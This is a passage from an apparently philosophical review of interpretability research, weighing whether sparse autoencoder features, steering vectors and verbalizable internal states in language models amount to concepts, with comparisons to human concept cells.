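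These results make it less plausible that features simply promote words in ordinary use. But disturbing a complicated system in many different states can also produce scattered effects. To show that the model uses a feature to choose the right word, researchers must check that removing the feature makes the model less likely to give the answer the context requires.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports a test of this kind for the simplest features, which fire on a single token. Removing such a feature from Gemma 2 2B damaged the tested token's score more than removing other features that were equally active at the same position. The difference appeared even among weakly active features, and it grew with activation. The other features had almost no effect on that score, though they may have affected different words. So these simple detectors affect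 the model's output even without steering, and their activation helps predict how much. Arad and colleagues' output score could easily miss this effect, since it measures what a feature does when researchers force it on in one short, neutral prompt.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

The most extensive comparison of detecting with acting comes from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested two Gemma 2 models. It took 500 descriptions of features at each of four places in the models and had another language model write text that did or did not involve what each one described. Some of the negative examples were made deliberately difficult by using a related word in a different sense.

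To test detection, the researchers measured how often a method gave a higher score to a passage with the concept than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. To test steering, they used each method to try to make the models include the concept in their responses to ordinary instructions. A language model graded each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a fluent response that included the concept but ignored the instruction would get no credit.

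| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, as labelled | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe, a direction trained to tell the two kinds of passage apart, was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. This can happen when a probe uses part of the model's state to cancel noise. Suppose the first number in the state is a concept's strength plus some background noise, and the second is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the concept's strength exactly, so a good probe uses the direction (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first number, while steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second.

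The probe's failure is therefore weak evidence about autoencoder features, which have separate weights for reading and writing. The last two rows of the table are more relevant. For the last row, Wu and colleagues replaced the originally labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept in a set of training examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. A critic can fairly cite this as evidence that the best detector of a concept is often not the feature that makes the model write about it.

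Poor labels may be partly responsible. Wu and colleagues took their descriptions from an automatic labelling system, which they said often favoured particular words and missed more abstract subjects. A feature with the wrong label, like the supposed coffee feature that responded to "coffin", might still detect and promote the same thing quite well.

Arad and colleagues answered by repeating the steering test on the larger model and dropping features with an output score below 0.1. In the two layers tested, the average steering scores were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. This is the two- to threefold improvement they claim. However, their scores were already 0.293 and 0.387 before they dropped any features, so selection accounts for only part of the gain. Since the test paired each concept with one feature, dropping a feature also removed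 its concept from the average. The result shows that some features steer well and that researchers can find them, but not that every concept has such a feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with subjects such as baseball. They measured how often each feature fired within a post and matched it with the tag that its firing best predicted. On several sites, the selected features steered the model about as well as LoRA had in the original tests. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. The features still did worse than simply asking the model to include the subject, although the paper's subtitle claims that autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

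They had also used Arad and colleagues' output score to select features. When they left it out and selected only by what each feature fired on, steering became only slightly worse. This surprised them, because a feature that correlates with a subject may have no effect on what the model writes. The result is evidence against a sharp division between features that detect and features that act.

One possible reason better detection helped here, when it had not helped Wu and colleagues, is that Jørgensen and Hansen required a feature to fire on at least one token in twenty throughout a post. This favours features that follow a subject over those that respond to a single word, and a feature for a subject seems better suited to making a whole response about that subject. They also used simpler labels, kept only the best matches and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. Their results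 therefore apply to a favourable selection of features, and many others could still be detectors that have little effect on the model's output.

### One concept in several features

The critic's argument also assumes that if a network has a concept, a single feature should both detect the concept's object and guide the network's response to it. People's concepts do not seem to work this way. Someone who has had a stroke may recognise a heron and know that it eats fish, but be unable to find the word "heron". She still has much of the concept, though she has lost one way of expressing it. A network could similarly use one feature to recognise a bridge in a description, others to retrieve facts about it and another to produce its name.

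There are signs that networks spread a single concept across several features. When Claude 3 Sonnet read the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active features included the famous feature for the bridge itself, along with features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks. Templeton and colleagues add that a model can specify something without having a feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

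Hoang and colleagues also needed many features to isolate the country a city is in. They looked for a small set they could copy from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, so that the model would answer "Japan" while its other answers about Paris stayed the same. Across many cities, their method selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the kind of autoencoder. With about 200 countries, that is roughly 14 to 65 features per country, although the method may have included some unnecessary ones.

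How a concept divides into features depends partly on the autoencoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which reports experiments on an image-processing network, points out that one autoencoder may split a feature that another keeps whole. Pairing features one to one between the two autoencoders would then fail to reproduce an ablation's effect, even if the second autoencoder had captured the same information.

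The training method also affects how well a feature's firing predicts its influence. Ordinary autoencoders learn to rebuild a model's state, including parts the model may not use. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead trained the features in each layer to predict those in the next, starting from the model's output and working backwards. They then removed the most active features and measured how much the model's predictions changed. On average over eight models, the change was larger than with features trained only to rebuild the model's state. Some of the gap between firing and influence therefore seems to come from how the autoencoder is trained rather than from the model.

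Kaneko and colleagues also traced some features from layer to layer. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, a feature for positive evaluations had a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. If a feature affects the output through its successors, asking whether it acts on the output directly may be the wrong test.

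This reply only partly helps the defender. A sprinkler system also has one part that detects smoke and another that releases water, but that does not give it a concept of fire. To count as a concept, the features have to work as a unit, because if a defender could call any collection of detecting and acting features a concept, no experiment would count against the claim.

Ablation could test for that. Suppose researchers remove the early features that respond to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. If one concept connects the parts, later features for the bridge's name and location should become less active, and the model should do worse at questions about either. If researchers remove only the late feature that promotes the name, the model should be less able to write "Golden Gate Bridge" but still able to answer whether the bridge is longer than a kilometre. These results would support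 crediting the network with something like a concept of the bridge, but that concept would belong to the group of features, so it would still be a mistake to call any one of them "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge".

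## Whether one feature serves many tasks

Clamping the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model treat other code as addition. Without clamping, the feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers, even those that add only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues found that it also fires at the end of any function definition that adds numbers. When they asked the model to run code with such a function, the feature had one of the ten largest attributions, so the model probably relies on it even when it isn't clamped.

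Defenders of features can cite cases like this in reply, arguing that a feature is integrated with the rest of the network in a way that a frog's detector is not. The frog's detector helps it catch prey and, as far as anyone knows, does little else. A person can use her concept of a fly to swat one, to count several, or to wonder where flies go in winter.

The addition feature is weaker evidence of integration than it seems. Functions with different names and definitions trigger it, but the experiments cover only one use of the feature, carrying out an addition. The answer varies with the numbers, just as the direction of the frog's tongue varies with the position of the fly, but the operation is always the same. The model might also use the feature to explain the function in a comment, or to judge whether the order of the numbers matters. Researchers could test this by ablating the feature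 and seeing whether the model got worse at these tasks too.

### Many triggers and many uses

The number of things that trigger a device doesn't determine how many uses its output has. Smoke, heat or a broken pane of glass can set off a fire bell, but its ringing has only one use. Bathroom scales respond only to weight, but their owner can use the reading to follow a diet, check a suitcase before a flight or weigh a cat.

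The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to text in several languages and to photographs, so many kinds of input can trigger it. This suggests that the model treats these inputs alike, but not that it can use the result in more than one way.

To show that one feature serves many tasks, researchers need to change a single internal state and observe the effect on different tasks. Suppose a model has read a sentence about France, and they replace the state that stands for France with the one that stands for China. If many processes use that state, the model should now name Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. The same state must also be responsible for each of these changes. A model with one France detector for questions about capitals and another for questions about languages would still have only single-purpose detectors, as a frog does, but more of them.

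### One task in several formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether models use the same internal state when the same task comes in different formats. They used four public language models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They gave each model short lists of examples such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". A model that picks up the pattern answers "dirty". The tasks covered seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, each in three formats: English examples, French or Spanish examples, and English multiple-choice questions.

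They then used two methods to find the attention heads involved. In the first, they paired the words in a prompt wrongly, so that "house" led to "cold" and "eagle" to "small". They replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly paired prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Adding the outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives what researchers call a function vector.

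In the other method, the researchers compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether they were more alike when both prompts involved the same relation, whatever the format. They did not consider the head's effect on the answer. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

The two methods' lists of top five heads had no heads in common in any of the four models, although the heads lay in similar layers. The lists overlapped further down, and in the smaller Qwen model 39 of the top 100 heads were the same. The function vectors also depended heavily on format. For a single relation, the vector from open-ended examples was almost at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions. The concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they kept some trace of the format.

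To compare the vectors by steering, the researchers wrote prompts with three pairs of opposites followed by two translations from English into French. Models usually continue with a translation. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French word a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. The researchers then added vectors for the relation of opposites. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

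| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | "su" and "dou", which begin French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model start a multiple-choice answer in a prompt that had no choices. This example fits the overall results, in which function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when they did not. In a version with Spanish prompts, concept vectors taken from English examples led the model towards the opposite word in Spanish. The concept vectors seem to have strengthened the relation while the prompt determined the language.

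### Why use and generality can come apart

A critic could take these results as support for the detector objection, because the states that best drive the task are tied to a format and the general states seem to have little effect.

Part of the explanation is that different formats need different outputs. The model may have to give the opposite of "hot" as "cold", as "froid" or as the letter of the right option. A state that is identical in all three cases cannot by itself determine which one the model writes, so something closer to the output has to combine the relation with the format. Similarly, a person needs different movements to say "cold" and to tick a box. A scientist who searched for the nerve signals that best restored each performance would find different ones, even if both performances drew on the same knowledge.

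But this cannot be the whole explanation. The spoiled prompts still had their format, and only the relation was missing. If later heads used a general signal about the relation, restoring that signal should have helped, yet the test did not pick out the concept heads, even when the researchers copied outputs between formats. Perhaps changing one head at a time has too little effect, but adding a whole concept vector to a prompt with no examples also did little. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can strengthen a task that is already present in the prompt but cannot start one.

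They hypothesize that the concept heads may either detect the relation and pass it to the function heads, which carry it out, or serve as a backup that the model seldom needs. Removing the concept heads while the model works on an intact prompt could help decide between these hypotheses. If the function vectors then became weaker or switched to the wrong relation, the model would be relying partly on the general state. If nothing changed, the critic's reading would gain support, although another part of the network might have compensated.

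These vectors are sums of head outputs rather than autoencoder features, and Opiełka and colleagues chose concept heads that did well on all seven relations together. Heads that carry only one relation could behave differently. The experiments show that a state can be general without having much effect, but not whether other states are both general and widely used.

### States that a model can put into words

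*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) looks for such states, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by looking for a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the state along the direction for "spider" should make the model more likely to write "spider", immediately or later, in a wide range of texts.

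They began by measuring how a small change in each number of a middle layer's state alters each number of the final layer's state, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these measurements over a thousand texts gives a table of numbers, J. If h is the state in the middle layer and u_w the list of weights that the model uses to compute the final score of word w, the method scores the word as

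u_w · (J h)

The averaging matters because many effects depend on context. If a direction raises the score of "eight" by 2 in one text about spiders' legs and has no effect in the other 999, its average effect on "eight" is only 0.002. Averaging leaves only a general tendency to make the model mention something.

The researchers use these scores to read which words a state favours, and they use the directions to swap one word for another. In the simplest case, the directions for France and China have length one and are at right angles. If the state extends 6 units along the France direction and 1 along the China direction, the swap subtracts 5 units of France, adds 5 of China, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

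In one experiment, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

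To test for many uses, Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one with France and China described earlier. They used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category, and made the same swap for every question. In 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, the answer that fitted the new word became the model's top choice. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53 per cent. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they tended to fail where the original word had scored weakly before the swap.

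A single state can therefore affect several kinds of answer, each appropriately. The success rate is far from perfect, but the successes are hard to explain if the model has a separate detector for every question.

A sceptic could still say that the China direction promotes all words associated with China and the question selects one of them. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence against this. If the spider direction itself promoted "8", swapping it should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. In the two-step questions, it took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model's layers.

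An experiment on counting is even harder to explain by association. Researchers gave the model a passage broken into lines of equal width and asked how many characters a line contained. The model answered 46. After a swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. When the researchers asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed the answer from F to S, the first letters of "forty" and "sixty". The letter S is not specially associated with the number 65, so the model seems to have used the number to work out the letter.

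The same passages also show the difference between a detector and a more widely available state within one network. When the researchers asked the model only to continue the text, it broke its lines at about the right width, so it must have had information about the width. But number words did not score highly, and the swap did not change where the lines ended. The width information seems to have served one routine task, much as the frog's fibre does, until a question required it for something else.

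A test with language gave a similar result. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping Spanish for French changed its answer about which language the passage was in and changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" scored highly during both kinds of task, so a high score does not show that the model is using the state.

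### How much of the activity qualifies

Only a small part of the model's activity takes this form. At a typical token in the middle layers, about 25 of the word directions were active above chance, and together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the state. The researchers found that only a small fraction of autoencoder features point in similar directions, though they did not give an exact share. The rest mostly relate to syntax and other low-level matters.

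This small part has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues recorded how the model's state changed when someone asked about a particular thing, and split that change into two parts. The part made up of word directions held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, swapping the word-direction part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the other part, adjusted to the same size, did so in 5 per cent.

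They also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but the model could still judge whether a review was positive and pick answers out of a passage about as well as before. Unlike the swaps, this test removes activity that arose on its own, so it is good evidence that the model ordinarily relies on these states for some tasks and not for others.

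These results support the view that some internal states are concepts more than the view that features in general are. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct all of a model's activity, most of which lies outside the part that Gurnee and colleagues found to be widely available. A feature picked at random is therefore more likely to resemble the signal that controls line breaks than the one that represents China. Calling all features concepts, even in a loose sense, hides this difference.

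The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that language models reproduce the brain structures the theory describes, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. They also do not claim that the method finds everything a model can use flexibly. It has directions only for single tokens, so it has none for "Golden Gate Bridge" as a whole. At some points, the highest-scoring words make no sense to a human reader.

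### Thinking of one thing while writing another

A concept should also be available when nothing in the current input calls for it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He compared the model's state on each token of the sentence with a direction recorded for that word. In every model he tested, the state lay further along this direction than along those for other unrelated words. When he told the model not to think about the word, the state lay less far along the word's direction, though usually still further than along the others.

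The instruction contains the word, so some of the activity could be left over from reading it. To test this, Lindsey tried prompts that mentioned the word without asking the model to think about it, such as "I often think about aquariums". Making these statements negative changed the activity much less than making the instruction negative did, or not at all. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as asking directly. So the model's response depends on what it is asked to do, not just on whether the word appears.

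In Claude Opus 4.1, the activity had faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In some older models it lasted through the last layer, more like an impulse to say the word. Lindsey thinks the ability probably uses some of the same mechanisms as talking about a subject on request, and may not require the model to be aware of its own states.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version in which the instruction did not name the word that later appeared. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, and "orange" scored highly. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" scored highly in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared. But in other tests, mentioning a word could activate it almost as strongly as asking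 the model to concentrate on it, so any single example like this needs a control.

A rhyme is a better test of use without a stimulus than keeping a word active while copying a sentence, which serves no further purpose. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model had "fight" active before it began the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model was using the planned ending to choose what came before it. "Fight" may have become active because soldiers suggest fighting, but the swap shows that the model used it to prepare words it had not yet written. This is close to what Prinz requires of a concept, and it involves a little of the planning that Camp emphasises.

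### Asking a model what is on its mind

Lindsey also ran a test much like the strict one proposed for the steered bridge feature. He told a model that someone might have inserted a thought into its processing and asked whether it detected one. In some trials he added the direction for a word or a style of writing, such as text in capital letters. With the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 each detected and identified the insertion about 20 per cent of the time. Their reports came at the start of their answers, before they had written anything that could have revealed it.

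Perhaps the inserted direction makes the model more likely to mention the word, and claiming to notice a thought gives it an opportunity to do so. To rule this out, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any subject if it noticed nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported the insertion in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

In the successful trials, the model also used the added state to answer a question about its own processing. But it failed in about four trials out of five, and Lindsey warns that the mechanism could be shallow and narrow. He adds that other details in the model's reports, such as how intense the thought seemed, may be made up.

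### Concept cells in people

Some cells in the human brain respond much as the bridge feature does. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single brain cells in people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her masked as Catwoman, and also to a drawing of her and to her written name. Neuroscientists later called such cells concept cells.

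In *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010), Moran Cerf and colleagues tested whether patients could control cells of this kind. Each patient looked at two overlaid pictures, each of which had made a different cell fire. A computer made one picture clearer and the other fainter depending on which cell was more active. The researchers told the patient to make one picture clearer by thinking about it, and patients succeeded in about 70 per cent of trials.

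Cerf's experiment resembles Lindsey's, in which a model was told to think about aquariums, but the two have different weaknesses. Cerf's patients could see the target picture, at least faintly, so they may have controlled the cells partly by directing their attention to it. Lindsey's model had no picture or description of an aquarium, but the word was in its instructions. Unlike the model, the patients also received constant feedback from the screen.

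A feature's resemblance to a concept cell cannot settle whether a network has a concept. A defender might argue that if a cell that fires for Halle Berry counts as a concept cell, the bridge feature should count as a concept feature. But calling it a concept cell is not evidence of what the cell does. Quian Quiroga's recordings show that many triggers make such cells fire, and Cerf's experiment shows that patients have some voluntary control over the firing. Neither shows that the same cell helps a patient remember which films Berry made or decide whether to see the next one. We know that the patient can do these things because we can ask her, and nobody supposes that one cell gives her the concept by itself, whereas whether the network has the concept at all is part of the dispute.

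### Combination and error

The swaps tested whether a model can use one state in many familiar questions. Evans's generality constraint also requires that a thinker be able to combine a concept with others in ways she has never met. China's capital and language appear many times in a model's training data. A harder test would use an invented rule, for example that a country's score in a game is the number of letters in its capital. Swapping France for China should then change the score from 5 (Paris) to 7 (Beijing). If the swap worked for many such rules, it would be much better evidence that the model can combine concepts freely.

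Even this would not show how a model binds concepts to their roles, which it must do to distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the contents of a state as a loose collection and does not show how they fit together. Researchers could follow each of "France beat China" and "China beat France" with "The capital of the winning country is" and look for the part of the state whose replacement changes which country won without removing either country.

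There is a hint of error detection in an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" and "damn" both scored highly in the middle layers. Across 40 subjects, "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials with this kind of instruction and words beginning with "fail" in 93 per cent. Neither appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the subject. Before the model was trained as a chatbot, "damn" appeared in only 30 per cent of trials and the "fail" words in 17 per cent.

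The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model assessing its own thinking. But they did not show that failing to suppress the thought caused the words to appear, and an instruction not to do something may prompt words about failure whether or not the model fails. They could test this by removing the forbidden subject's direction while leaving the instruction in place, and checking whether "damn" disappears. Even if it did, the model would only have noticed a lapse in following instructions, whereas Allen's conditions concern mistaking one thing for another and learning from the mistake.
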